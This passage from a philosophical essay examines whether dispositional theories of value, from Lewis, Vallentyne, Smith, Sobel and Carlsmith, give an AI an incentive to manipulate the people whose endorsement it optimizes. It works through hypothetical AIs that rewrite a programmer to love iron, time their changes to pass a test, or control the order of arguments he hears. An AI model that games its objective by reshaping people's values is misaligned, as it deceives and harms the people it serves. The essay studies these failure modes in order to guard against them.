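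On both readings, membership depends on resemblance to the speaker, so the original programmer has no protection. When the rewritten programmer says "we", he means the lovers of iron, a group that no longer includes his former self. An AI that rewrote half of humanity would leave two groups, each able to say "we" and exclude the other. To protect the original programmer, defenders of the theory must specify whose "we" counts, and when.

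Lewis also asked whether value and our dispositions merely happen to coincide or must coincide. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) quotes his answer. When we investigate values, he wrote, we ignore any supposed possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and his theory explains why: "no such possibility exists." He granted that counterexamples are not obviously impossible. But he wanted a detailed story in which some specific thing is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse, and he had no idea how to supply the details. Svavarsdóttir thinks theology could supply them. She concludes that Lewis has not shown his theory to be a correct analysis of the ordinary concept of value, though someone might still defend it as a proposal for reforming that concept.

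The future full of iron isn't a counterexample to either version of the theory, though it may look like the story Lewis asked for, since people there value something worthless. On a rigid version, our present dispositions fix what is valuable, and we aren't disposed to value the iron, so value and disposition still match. On a non-rigid version, they also match, because the iron is valuable in that future and people there are disposed to value it. Lewis's remark therefore doesn't show which version he held, and his readers disagree. Vallentyne lists him among the defenders of rigid accounts, while López de Sa attributes the non-rigid version to him. Lewis wrote that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, which is evidence against a plainly non-rigid reading. But he was uneasy about how close it comes to implying this,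 which would be odd if he thought the word "actually" had solved the problem.

### Fixing a world and fixing a time

The example of the programmer who grew up wanting Y concerns a world that never comes about, whereas an AI that changes what a programmer wants does so in the actual world. If he wants X on Monday and the AI manipulates him overnight so that he wants Y on Tuesday, he actually has both dispositions, one on each day. Judging value by "our actual dispositions" therefore requires specifying which day's dispositions count.

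Let D(w, t) stand for what people in world w at time t are disposed to value under ideal conditions, and let @ stand for the actual world. The versions then differ over which dispositions settle what is good on Tuesday:

| Version | Dispositions that settle what is good on Tuesday | Verdict on iron after the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rigid | D(w, Tuesday), for whichever world w the outcome is in | Good |
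| World fixed, time left open | D(@, Tuesday) | Good |
| World and time both fixed | D(@, Monday) | Worthless |

Specifying the actual world without also specifying a time makes no difference to the verdict. This is easy to overlook because a philosopher who imagines people with strange values doesn't bring them into existence, whereas an AI chooses among possible futures and makes one actual, along with the dispositions people have in it. If the AI's goal refers to people "as they actually are" and leaves the time open, the phrase includes the people in the future it brings about. In the notation of the utility table, the AI is still maximizing U(d, o) with d free to vary.

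Vallentyne calls an account rigid only if the relevant dispositions and conditions stay the same whatever the time, world and agent of the action being judged. Such an account can condemn the iron, provided that it fixes the dispositions and conditions at a time before the AI's influence.

Choosing the time is harder. A common kind of rigid account, which Vallentyne calls speaker-indexed, uses the dispositions that the speaker's society has when the speaker makes the judgment. For an AI, the corresponding moment would be when its designers give it the goal. A practical reason to choose that moment is that people deciding today whether to build a machine can only decide by what they care about today. But this doesn't show that Monday's dispositions are wiser than Tuesday's, and the rewritten programmer could give the same reason for relying on his own dispositions.

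It also doesn't show that Monday's dispositions are free of manipulation. By the time designers switch on a powerful AI, advertisers and recommender systems may have spent years shaping what people want. Choosing an earlier date doesn't avoid the problem, because Koons's argument against innocent dispositions applies to every date, since somebody brought those people up as well. A date early enough to precede every suspect influence would also make value depend on people who approved of much that we now condemn. To choose a date "before the influence", a theorist first has to say which influence matters. If the answer is that the AI's influence matters because it corrupts people's judgment, as a good teacher's does not, then the corruption explains what went wrong, and the date only keeps it out of the calculation.

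Letting the date move forward each day doesn't avoid the choice. On Monday, an AI might judge the whole future by the dispositions people have that day, and on Tuesday by the ones they have then. On Monday it would gain nothing by changing the programmer's dispositions, but it would have a reason to keep them from changing, since after a change it would work for something else. This is one way for an AI to cause lock-in, which means holding people to the values they had at one moment. If the AI instead tries to score as high as possible each day by that day's dispositions, it again gains by making people want iron.

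Some rigid accounts don't need to specify a time at which dispositions are fixed. An ideal observer theory defines wrongness by what perfectly rational and benevolent beings would disapprove of, and nothing an AI does to humans changes how such beings would respond. Vallentyne raises an objection that he credits to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Real people are neither perfectly rational nor perfectly benevolent, so it isn't clear why the reactions of such different beings should matter to them.

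### Vallentyne's argument that rigid versions are objectivist

Vallentyne argues that if one fixed set of dispositions is used to judge everything, the dispositions no longer play the role that made the theory attractive. Suppose, in his example, that a theory defines wrongness by what a fixed group would disapprove of at a fixed time. For this to be plausible, the group must be reacting to something about the action, such as the pain it causes, and not responding at random. So some features of actions are enough to provoke the group's disapproval, and these might include deception, broken agreements and the infliction of pain. We can join all such features into one long "either this or that" feature, which an action has exactly when the group would disapprove of it. Because the group and the conditions never vary, this holds in every possible world. Two features that necessarily go together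 are, on Vallentyne's understanding, the same feature. Wrongness is therefore the long feature, and actions would have it even if nobody were left to disapprove.

Vallentyne compares wrongness with water. We might pick out water as the stuff we drink and that fills rivers, but water is a chemical structure, H₂O, which has no necessary connection with drinking. If something else filled the rivers in the future, it would not be water. Similarly, on a rigid account, our disapproval helps to identify wrongness but plays no part in what wrongness is. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, the view that moral properties do not depend on anyone's responses.

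The argument relies on a broad idea of what counts as a property. Some philosophers would deny that "either weighs two kilograms or moves at twenty kilometres an hour" is a genuine property, since it combines unrelated things, so they can resist the claim that wrongness is a single objective property. This matters little for the design of an AI, which could avoid everything on the list whether or not the list amounts to one property.

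The argument implies that an AI should treat approval as evidence about what to pursue, not as the goal itself. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Similarly, an AI that makes people love iron raises their approval of iron without making iron good. On this account, the AI is clearly making an error.

The AI still has to work out the target by studying people, because nobody can write down Vallentyne's list, just as Yudkowsky's adding calculator can't print out its own question. If the AI gets the target wrong, it may pursue the wrong thing with great determination. Later complaints would count against its answer only if they showed something about what people were disposed to value at the fixed time. The rigid view removes a reason to manipulate people, but makes getting their dispositions at that time right extremely important.

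A rigid theorist can accept being called an objectivist. Vallentyne grants that such a theory may explain why we call one objective property wrongness rather than another. Lewis called his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, and a rigid theory does this too. But the rigid theorist gives up some of the appeal of dispositional theories, which were meant to ground value in the concerns of beings with minds. A rigid theory grounds it in the concerns that some beings had at one time.

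López de Sa also argues that it is part of the concept of goodness that we would desire what is good after suitable reflection, leaving aside weakness of will. This is bound to be true on a non-rigid theory, but on a rigid theory it fails for people whose dispositions differ from those we have now. The people of the iron future could reflect indefinitely without desiring anything that is good by Monday's standard. A rigid theorist can answer that the link is only supposed to hold for people who can recognize what is valuable, and that the rewriting has destroyed this ability. This answer is consistent, but the lovers of iron could equally say that Monday's programmer is unable to recognize what is valuable.

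### Loving Leningrad

Michael Smith (1989) raised an objection about this symmetry in the symposium where Lewis first published his theory. Smith was replying to Philippa Foot, who had argued that morality doesn't need the backing of reason because good people can simply love justice and liberty, as the citizens of Leningrad loved their city. During the siege, the citizens were not troubled that only their shared devotion, which they might not have had, stood between them and the German army.

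Smith thinks that the comparison fails. If citizens of Leningrad had to say why they loved its features and not Berlin's, they would eventually say that they grew up there. They would be content with that answer, and it would be absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. People who fight for justice, by contrast, believe that justice deserves their devotion and that someone who cares nothing for it is making a mistake. Smith says they would rightly panic if they came to think that their concern for justice could only be explained by their upbringing and never justified. They could still dislike people who don't care about justice, but they could no longer disapprove of them.

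Smith thinks we don't need to take dislikes very seriously. It annoys him when people grin all the time, and he would happily lose this distaste if someone gave him a way and a reason to.

Smith once suggested, roughly, that rigidity distinguishes the love of justice from the distaste for grinning. On this view, I dislike not only people who are indifferent to justice but also the person I would have been had I been indifferent to it, so I can't calmly consider becoming that person. Smith later found this unsatisfying, because in another possible world he cares only for himself and dislikes his actual self for caring about anything else. Each self condemns the other, and fixing the standard at one of them doesn't make that one any less arbitrary.

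The programmer is in the same position. On Monday he is repelled by the lover of iron he would become, and on Tuesday, after the change, he thinks his former self was blind to iron's value. A rigid theory lets him fix value on each day by the dispositions he has then. Smith's remark about grinning adds to the problem, because an AI that can rewrite people can offer both a way to change their dispositions and a motive for doing so. If the programmer came to regard his aversion to an iron future as a mere dislike, he might accept the offer.

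Yudkowsky's fixed question suggests a reply. When asked what is wrong with the iron future, the programmer can say that nobody in it has any fun or any friends, if that is true, without mentioning his own feelings. People usually give reasons of this sort, which are about the future rather than about themselves. But the lover of iron can also give reasons about the future, such as how much iron there is and how long it will last. Each man's reasons would convince only someone who shares his dispositions, so the reply explains why the programmer's judgment isn't about himself but doesn't show that his argument is better.

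A blunter reply is that nobody can have what Smith is asking for. Smith quotes Simon Blackburn, who called the hope of proving wicked people unreasonable the "holy grail of moral philosophy". Blackburn thought that morality always ultimately depends on desires we have to take for granted, though we can encourage them. Smith answers that even our confidence that 7 + 5 = 12 rests at some point on a disposition we take for granted, and that this doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary. A rigid theorist could say the same about Monday's dispositions, but the answer is weaker for value because people disagree more about value than about arithmetic.

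Smith's own remedy is that reason requires caring about justice, so all rational creatures would come to share that concern. Lewis doubted that calling this "rational necessity" helps. Without some such remedy, Smith's objection limits what a rigid theorist can claim. An AI whose target is fixed by Monday's dispositions has no incentive to change anyone's dispositions, however arbitrary they are, and if it makes iron anyway, it has failed at its task. But the theorist can't show that an AI built by people who love iron, and faithful to them, would be making any mistake.

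### What later speakers could truly say

Another objection is that if everyone fixes value by the dispositions of their own time, the word "good" behaves somewhat like "here" or "now", which refer to different places and times depending on who uses them and when. Vallentyne points out that, on a speaker-indexed account, the sentence "Abortion is wrong" may express different claims at different times. The people of the iron future could then say "iron is good" and be right, because they would be following the same rule we do and using "good" to refer to what they are disposed to value. This is one way to understand Lewis's discomfort, since on this theory the AI made the sentence "iron is good" true without making iron good.

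The rigid theorist can reply that changing what a sentence means doesn't change what we were talking about. If the AI led people in the future to use the word "water" for petrol, they could truly say "water burns", but the AI wouldn't have made water flammable. Likewise, we want to know whether the iron future is good in our sense of the word, and it isn't.

The reply is sound, but the comparison is imperfect. People who call petrol "water" have only changed a label, whereas the lovers of iron use "good" as we do, to guide their choices and to praise what they admire. Vallentyne mentions a way to deny that what they say is true, though he doesn't pursue it. One could give priority to the first use of the word, as some philosophers do for names, and hold that later speakers inherit its reference through a chain of use. The lovers of iron would then be saying something false in a language they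 share with us. But this fixes value by the dispositions of the word's first users, who lived long before the designers. It also requires an unbroken chain, and an AI that can reshape people's desires could presumably get them to adopt a new word.

The practical question for designers is how the AI interprets its instructions. Suppose they tell it to do what is good. If it uses the meaning the word had when they gave the instruction, later changes in usage don't affect what it should do. If it uses whatever the word means to the people alive when it acts, it can make the instruction easier to satisfy by changing those people, so its own actions help determine whether it has succeeded.

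### What the rigid view rules out

Fixing both a world and an earlier time removes the reward for changing people's dispositions, but it doesn't forbid the AI to change them. An AI that wants to produce X might still rewrite the programmer so that he works harder at producing it or stops getting in the way. Only the content of the original dispositions can count against this. Most people care about not having their minds rewritten, so a standard that includes everything they value would usually count the rewriting as a loss, but enough X could outweigh that loss.

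The AI gains nothing by controlling people's information if the theory fixes both their dispositions and the conditions of judgment, as López de Sa's rigid formula does. A lie told on Tuesday does not change what the programmer would have valued on Monday with full information. If the theory fixed only the dispositions and let "ideal conditions" mean whatever people later count as ideal, the AI could instead influence what they count as ideal.

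The idealization process is harder to protect from manipulation. A complete record of the programmer on Monday would establish how he would respond to any given series of arguments, but not which series counts as thinking the matter through. If the order of the arguments affects his conclusion, his dispositions on Monday don't determine a single answer, and an AI can choose the answer by choosing the order. The theorist therefore has to specify a procedure too, and justify it.

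The view offers no protection against options that win approval for bad reasons. The programmer already has his biases on Monday, and a theory that fixes his dispositions as they are then also fixes his biases. An AI could search for the outcome that he would endorse most warmly because of some weakness that survives reflection, and that outcome would be good by the rigid standard. Later people who had outgrown the weakness could not overrule him, since their dispositions don't count. A theorist who wants to say that his endorsement was defective has to find the defect in the conditions under which he gave it.

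## The view that manipulated endorsement was never ideal

Such a defect may be that the AI did not obtain endorsement "under ideal conditions", which Lewis's schema requires. No dispositional theorist thinks that what people favour when they are drunk or deceived settles what is valuable, and a defender of the theory can likewise dismiss what people favour after an AI has manipulated them. On this view, the designers of the AI in the utility table wanted it to satisfy endorsement under ideal conditions, but it produced endorsement under bad ones. A theorist who says this doesn't have to choose a date at which to fix people's dispositions, or accept that iron atoms became valuable once the programmer wanted them. But the reply works only if the ideal conditions, once spelled out, exclude what the AI did.

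### What full acquaintance excludes

Lewis's condition is full imaginative acquaintance with the thing valued, which means imagining completely and accurately what it would be like. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis did not require people to know every truth, only to have perfectly accurate powers of imagination. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held earlier versions of the idea. Mill let people acquainted with two options judge which is better, and Sidgwick asked what someone would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. Sobel's examples of people who are badly placed to judge their own good include a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although the marriage would be doomed, and someone who would love pineapple but has no wish to taste it.

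Requiring full acquaintance works well against an AI that controls what people know. Someone who approves of a heap of fake diamonds would stop approving if they accurately pictured what was in it. An AI also gains nothing by telling only carefully chosen truths, because an accurate picture would include whatever the AI left out. The condition also rules out some approval that people give for bad reasons. A viewer who vividly imagined how the fortieth video in a series would feel might no longer want to watch them all. But approval based on a bias would still count if the bias survived this exercise.

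But the rewritten programmer can imagine a future full of iron atoms as accurately as anyone and still want it, because his response depends on his dispositions.

Sometimes acquaintance itself changes people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a machine that induces bliss, whose users regularly come to regard time in it as the highest good. A woman who now cares more about other things learns that she would come to agree if she tried it. Full acquaintance with life in the machine presumably requires knowing what it feels like, and knowing this would change her mind. It is unclear whether she would then have discovered something she had been missing or acquired an addiction she approved of. Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An AI that wanted people to be easy to please could therefore respect Lewis's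 condition and search for accurate experiences that would make them so.

### Smith's principles for all rational agents

Smith's version of the dispositional theory has stricter ideal conditions, which govern how people reason as well as what they can imagine. On his account, an act is right if and only if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by certain principles that hold for every rational creature.

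Smith takes as his model a principle that hardly anyone disputes. If something is worth doing, and you can do it by a certain means, then using that means is worth doing to that extent. Someone who accepts both premises but denies the conclusion reasons badly, much like someone who believes "p" and "if p then q" but not "q". Smith adds that a person who judges an act desirable but has no desire at all to do it, as can happen in depression or exhaustion, is also irrational. The principle therefore applies to desires as well as beliefs.

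A moral principle could work in the same way. Smith's example, which he calls the principle of limited altruism, is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is to that extent desirable. If this holds for all rational creatures, a man who knows that he could relieve a stranger's pain and has no desire to do so is making an error in reasoning, whether his indifference came from his upbringing or from an AI.

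Suppose the programmer's iron production leaves people in pain. The rewritten programmer doesn't care, but if he deliberated by the principle of limited altruism, he would come to want to help them. If there were enough principles of this kind, the original and the rewritten programmer would end up with the same desires after ideal deliberation. The AI could still make him crave iron and praise it, but that wouldn't change his idealized endorsement, which is what the AI optimizes for.

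This protection works only if such principles exist, and Smith did not claim to have shown that they do. He argued that people conceive of moral requirements as requirements of reason. He accepted that they may be wrong, in which case every judgment that an act is right is strictly false on his analysis. People might then prefer to revise their idea of rightness. One revision he mentions is a relativistic dispositional theory, under which manipulation would again be advantageous.

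Smith's theory also covers less than Lewis's, because it concerns only rightness, while Lewis's concerns value in general. Smith regarded the two as compatible. He thinks we are fairly content to call a disagreement about whether Turner or Pollock is the better painter a difference in taste, but we resist saying this about disagreements over justice. Both theories could therefore be true, in which case an AI could not make cruelty right but could make almost any harmless thing worth having. The principle of limited altruism requires the programmer to relieve pain, but it doesn't imply that he should prefer friendship to iron in a world without pain.

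### A convergent process and a divergent one

Simple arithmetic shows what an AI could gain by altering people's dispositions. Suppose a number from 0 to 100 measures how much a person cares about iron compared with everything else, and idealization consists of ten rounds of reflection.

In a convergent process, each round halves the distance between the person's number and 20, so x becomes 20 + ½(x − 20). In a divergent process, each round multiplies the number's distance from 50 by 1.5, stopping at 0 or 100. Reflection might diverge in this way if people resolved each conflict among their values in favour of whichever side was already slightly stronger.

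| Process and starting point | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent, from 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.99 |
| Convergent, from 90 | 55 | 37.5 | 28.75 | 20.07 |
| Divergent, from 49 | 48.5 | 47.75 | 46.6 | 0 |
| Divergent, from 51 | 51.5 | 52.25 | 53.4 | 100 |

In the convergent process, an AI that moves someone from 10 to 90 changes the final verdict by less than a tenth of a point. In the divergent process, an AI that moves someone from 49 to 51 changes the verdict from complete indifference to complete devotion. Dividing the change in the final number by the change in the starting number measures how manipulable each process is. The result is about 0.001 for the convergent process and 50 for the divergent one, and it would be 1 if reflection left people exactly as they were. The more an AI can gain by changing people's starting points, the more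 the idealized verdict depends on those starting points.

Convergence removes only the incentive to change starting points. An AI that could replace the 20 in the convergent process with 100 would make everyone end up devoted to iron, whatever they cared about before, so influence over the process would be more useful to it than influence over any individual. The order of arguments can matter too. Suppose one argument halves a person's distance from 20 and another, the argument for iron, halves it from 100. Someone who starts at 60 and hears them in that order moves to 40 and then to 70. In the reverse order, he moves to 80 and then to 50. If he hears the pair repeatedly, he settles at about 73 when the argument for iron comes last and at about 47 when it comes first, wherever he started. The AI would then have no reason to change his starting point, but it would have a good reason to control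 the order in which he hears the arguments.

Convergence also does not show that people have arrived anywhere good. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an idea could capture every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take, and still be in some sense wrong. If the outcome of idealization creates value, it is hard to explain how such an idea could be wrong. Smith can explain it because he expects people to agree only if they follow valid principles, so agreement caused by anything else would not count.

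### Carlsmith's case for divergence

*Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes nonconvergence as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect it even among idealized versions of a single person.

Carlsmith begins with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a special slot. Someone could make this robot far more knowledgeable and confirm that its values were preserved by checking that the slot still held the same instruction. But there would be little need to idealize the robot, because anyone could read its values directly from the slot. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought form a tangle, which idealization is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. A theorist therefore can't require idealization to leave a person's values unchanged, because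 on this theory the person's values are whatever the process produces.

Information may not settle every conflict among a person's values. Carlsmith agrees with David Hume that facts about the world do not determine what anyone should want for its own sake. He argues that if this is true of the facts people know now, it will still be true when they know all of them. Someone torn between loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers could learn every fact and remain torn. He and Smith differ mainly on this point. If there are principles that lead every rational creature from the fact that someone is in pain to a desire to help, facts and good reasoning can settle at least some conflicts about ends.

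General standards of good reasoning may not fill the gap. When people test moral principles against their intuitions about cases, for instance, they have to decide how much weight to give simplicity in judging a simple principle that has strange results. Carlsmith considers using whatever balance works in physics and mathematics, where we can check the answers, but asks why it should carry over to ethics. Simplicity may be a good guide in science because the truth there is often simple, but if value depends on attitudes, there is no truth about value independent of them that simplicity could help us find.

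People who reach full information by different routes might also end up with different values. People acquire many of their values through accidents, such as whom they meet and which books they read first, and Carlsmith sees no guarantee that reading everything would erase these effects. He also thinks a mind able to hold "full information" would be more like a god than a well-read human, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny machines. It admits it can't explain the appeal, and that the machines probably aren't conscious. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either that world or a world of happy puppies. The being warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith cannot tell whether it sees something precious or has simply become an alien.

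None of this proves that idealization diverges, which Carlsmith treats as an empirical question. He guesses that people's conclusions depend a fair amount on where they start, but he thinks there could be a good deal of agreement without full convergence. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake.

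This partial agreement gives less protection against an optimizer than it seems to, because it holds only among the people Carlsmith might become, starting from his present mind. The rewritten programmer's possible idealized selves may agree about iron as firmly as Carlsmith's do about bricks. Where agreement holds across a wide range of starting points, as it might for the badness of pain, the AI would have to make a larger change to escape it. The AI could still exploit any question on which idealized people disagree, and would look for those where a small intervention has a large effect.

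### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

If idealization can't be relied on to undo manipulation, a theorist could add that conditions are ideal only when nobody has manipulated the person. This requires a definition of manipulation. If manipulating people means leading them away from what is valuable, the theory is circular, because it defines ideal conditions in terms of the value they were supposed to explain. The theorist could instead list forbidden influences, such as drugs and brain surgery, but would then need a reason to forbid brain surgery and allow good teaching, other than wanting to get certain answers.

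The philosopher David Enoch asks more generally why a theorist should idealize people's attitudes if those attitudes create value. In Sobel's summary, Enoch compares idealization to looking after a watch. People charge the battery and clean the mechanism because they want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, they would have no such reason. Yudkowsky's calculator that reports its own output is like a watch that determines the time. A theorist who calls manipulated endorsement a bad reading therefore has to explain what endorsement is supposed to measure.

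An obvious reason to appeal to idealized attitudes is that they give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch replies that one could devise many theories to fit our judgments about cases, so a good theory needs some further reason in its favour. Lewis had offered a different reason, that people who aren't sure whether something is good often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that its value is already there to detect. He concedes that his argument has much less force against someone who proposes to revise the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel counts Lewis among the philosophers who have offered their theories as such revisions.

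Sobel answers that idealization gives people an accurate understanding of what they are choosing, and that this purpose doesn't depend on any prior facts about value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, careful testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win, because they want her to be right about how each flavour tastes, not about which one deserves to win. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false idea of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. A theorist who thinks desires create value therefore has good reason to consult the desires people would have if they saw their options accurately.

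This seems a good answer to Enoch's general question, but it doesn't justify a ban on manipulation. Suppose an AI alters the woman's taste buds the night before so that she loves sardine ice cream. The testers can follow every precaution, and she will still choose it, knowing exactly how it tastes to her. Her desire responds fully to the flavour as she will experience it. Loeb (1995) identifies a similar motive behind full-information theories, the intuition that fully informed motivations are better than uninformed ones. The programmer who loves iron may be as well informed as the one who didn't. Accuracy is a reason to exclude lies and confusion, but a theorist who also wants to exclude rewriting needs another reason.

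Enoch responded to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and philosophers have not settled the dispute. Dorsey argues that subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes determine what is good for them, requires idealized attitudes, but that both critics and defenders have misunderstood the role of idealization. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, Reitsma (2026) criticizes an account based on an idealized agent and favours a simpler form of subjectivism.

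The missing reason for banning manipulation might come from people's own attitudes rather than from the theorist. Sobel mentions a proposal by Connie Rosati to count the desires we would have under conditions we find authoritative when we are sober and aware. On Monday, the programmer would not accept brain surgery as a way of improving his judgment, so what he wanted after the surgery wouldn't count.

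Carlsmith sees several problems with letting people's present attitudes determine the procedure for reflection. People may be as conflicted about how to reflect as about what they value. Some would choose procedures that settle their beliefs early and never expose them to the facts. The proposal also makes their views about procedure infallible, but someone who learns that her favoured way of reflecting would destroy something she loves might reasonably take this as evidence against the procedure.

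Asking which procedure people would choose after idealization avoids treating those views as infallible, but it makes things worse because, as Carlsmith observes, an idealization can easily win the approval of the person it produces. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips would probably believe the brainwashing had enlightened him. Likewise, if the programmer decides on Tuesday whether the surgery improved his judgment, he will say that it did. If only his view on Monday counts, the theorist is again choosing a date, which the appeal to ideal conditions was supposed to make unnecessary.

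### Dispositions that vanish when tested

Idealization can also change the person whose attitudes it is meant to reveal. Sobel recalls an objection he once raised to full-information theories. Someone comparing all of her possible first kisses would have to know what each would be like. But after experiencing several, she could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone. What she would say after idealization might therefore differ from what she was disposed to say before it.

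A disposition to endorse something can't be defined simply as the fact that one would endorse it under ideal conditions. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, builds on work by C. B. Martin to explain why definitions of this form fail. The simple definition is that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. On this definition, a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass, exactly like the others from the same production line. The sorcerer leaves it alone but is ready, the moment anyone strikes it, to cast a spell that makes it sturdy before it can break. The glass is as fragile as the others, yet it would not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

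The reverse can happen too. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* describes a sorcerer who waits until someone is about to strike a sturdy glass, then makes it fragile so that it breaks. The glass would break if struck, although it isn't fragile until the sorcerer changes it.

An AI could do what either sorcerer does. It might leave the programmer alone all week, but be ready to give him a love of iron the instant anyone put him in ideal conditions and asked what he valued. Throughout the week, it would be true that he would endorse iron if idealized, but false that he was disposed to endorse it. The AI might also be ready to remove his concern for his friends as soon as the questioning began. An AI that aims at what people would endorse if idealized could score well in these ways, but one that aims at what people are disposed to endorse could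 not, provided that there is a better definition of a disposition.

Lewis supplied one. He assumed that every disposition has a causal basis, which is some property of the thing that combines with the stimulus to produce the response. In a glass, it might be the way the molecules bond. His repaired analysis keeps this basis in place during the test:

- x has, at time t, the disposition to respond to stimulus s with response r if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t that meets the following condition.
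- If s occurred at t and x kept B until some later time t′, then s and x's having B would together cause r, and nothing else about x's intrinsic nature would be missing from the cause.

The definition requires the basis B to last until t′ because many responses take time, as when cracks spread through a glass. B has to be intrinsic, a matter of what x itself is like, because otherwise a weakling with a large and violent brother would count as dangerous in his own right. And B has to be x's whole contribution to the response because a glass might have only part of what makes things fragile and gain the rest when struck. Lewis also considered keeping the whole intrinsic character of the glass fixed, but a glass that could not bend or vibrate could not break. Likewise, someone whose entire mind stayed fixed could not reflect, so the test has to preserve the basis of what he values while letting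 the rest of his mind change.

Applied to the programmer, the analysis ignores anything the AI does to the basis of his values during the test. If his concern for his friends has a basis in his brain, one asks what he would endorse if he became fully acquainted with his options and kept that basis. The answer doesn't depend on an AI that is waiting to remove it. But the analysis takes the basis from the time of the test, so the result depends on when the AI intervenes. Suppose that someone tests the original programmer on Tuesday:

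| When the AI gives him a love of iron | Would he endorse iron if idealized on Tuesday? | Just before the test, is he disposed to endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No |
| During the test | Yes | No |
| On Monday night | Yes | Yes |

An AI that acts on Monday night is more like a glassblower than the sorcerer. Lewis mentions that glassblowers heat-treat new joints, which really does make them less fragile. Similarly, if the AI changes the programmer's brain before the test, his love of iron has a real basis by Tuesday. The repaired analysis then holds that basis fixed and excludes the effect of any attempt to restore his old values during the test. One could instead apply the analysis to the basis he had on Monday morning, but this would again require a reason for preferring the earlier date.

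The analysis also leaves the case of the bliss machine unresolved. Lewis accepts that a thing can have opposite dispositions at once. A glass might have one property that would make it break if struck and another that would remove the first and keep it whole. Similarly, the woman may have a basis for valuing her friends above bliss and a basis, in the way her brain learns from reward, for losing that preference once she knows what the machine feels like. She would be disposed both to rank her friends first and to rank bliss first, and full acquaintance would set off both dispositions, although only one would show. A theorist who calls the outcome a corruption has to explain why her love of her friends expresses what she values and her susceptibility to reward does not.

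An AI with time to prepare would not need to interfere with the test. It could change people gradually beforehand, and the love of iron it gave them could be as much a part of their nature as anything they had cared about since childhood. Their state on the day of the test may then contain no trace of the manipulation, and the only difference would be in how they came to be that way.

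## The view that the error lies in how people were changed

If the programmer's love of iron differs from his other values only in how he came to have it, any objection to it has to rest on that history. Someone who takes this view can accept that the programmer really values iron, and even that iron is valuable in his world, and still object to what the AI did to him.

The objection may be that the AI wronged the programmer, as a thief wrongs an owner who never notices the loss. Or it may be that an endorsement with this history doesn't count, so the programmer's approval gives the AI no reason to make iron. Similarly, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A surgeon who manipulates a patient into agreeing to an operation has no permission to perform it,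 even if the patient's agreement is sincere.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Both versions of the objection need an account of what manipulation is. In debates about free will, the word usually refers to reprogramming most or all of someone's mind, which is close to what happened to the programmer. Ordinary manipulation is milder and includes guilt trips, nagging, charm and playing on a person's fears.

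On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine. But people can still reason under nagging or peer pressure, and they usually know that someone is trying to influence them. If the account instead covers every non-rational influence, dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking also count as manipulation.

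Another account treats manipulation as trickery that puts someone in a faulty state of mind. The fault may be a false belief, but Robert Noggle's version also includes inappropriate emotions and paying too much attention to less important things. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says that it avoids counterexamples that seriously undermined its rivals, though he rejects it. The account does not easily explain emotional blackmail, because the victim may understand the situation perfectly. Emotional blackmail is easier to explain if manipulation is pressure weaker than coercion, as when a patient takes a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. Most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among others.

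Some philosophers focus on the manipulator's attitude instead. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Klenk holds that manipulators disregard whether their methods reveal reasons to the people they influence.

Klenk's account is useful for AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever gets the most engagement. On Klenk's account, the algorithm manipulates users if it operates without regard for their reasons, though some would deny this because it intends nothing. An AI that chooses messages only for their effect on predicted endorsement meets that condition, even if every message happens to contain a good reason.

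### What makes manipulation wrong

The simplest objection to manipulation, that it harms people, is hard to apply to an AI that gives people what they wholeheartedly endorse. Few philosophers rely on harm alone, because manipulating people for their own good also seems objectionable.

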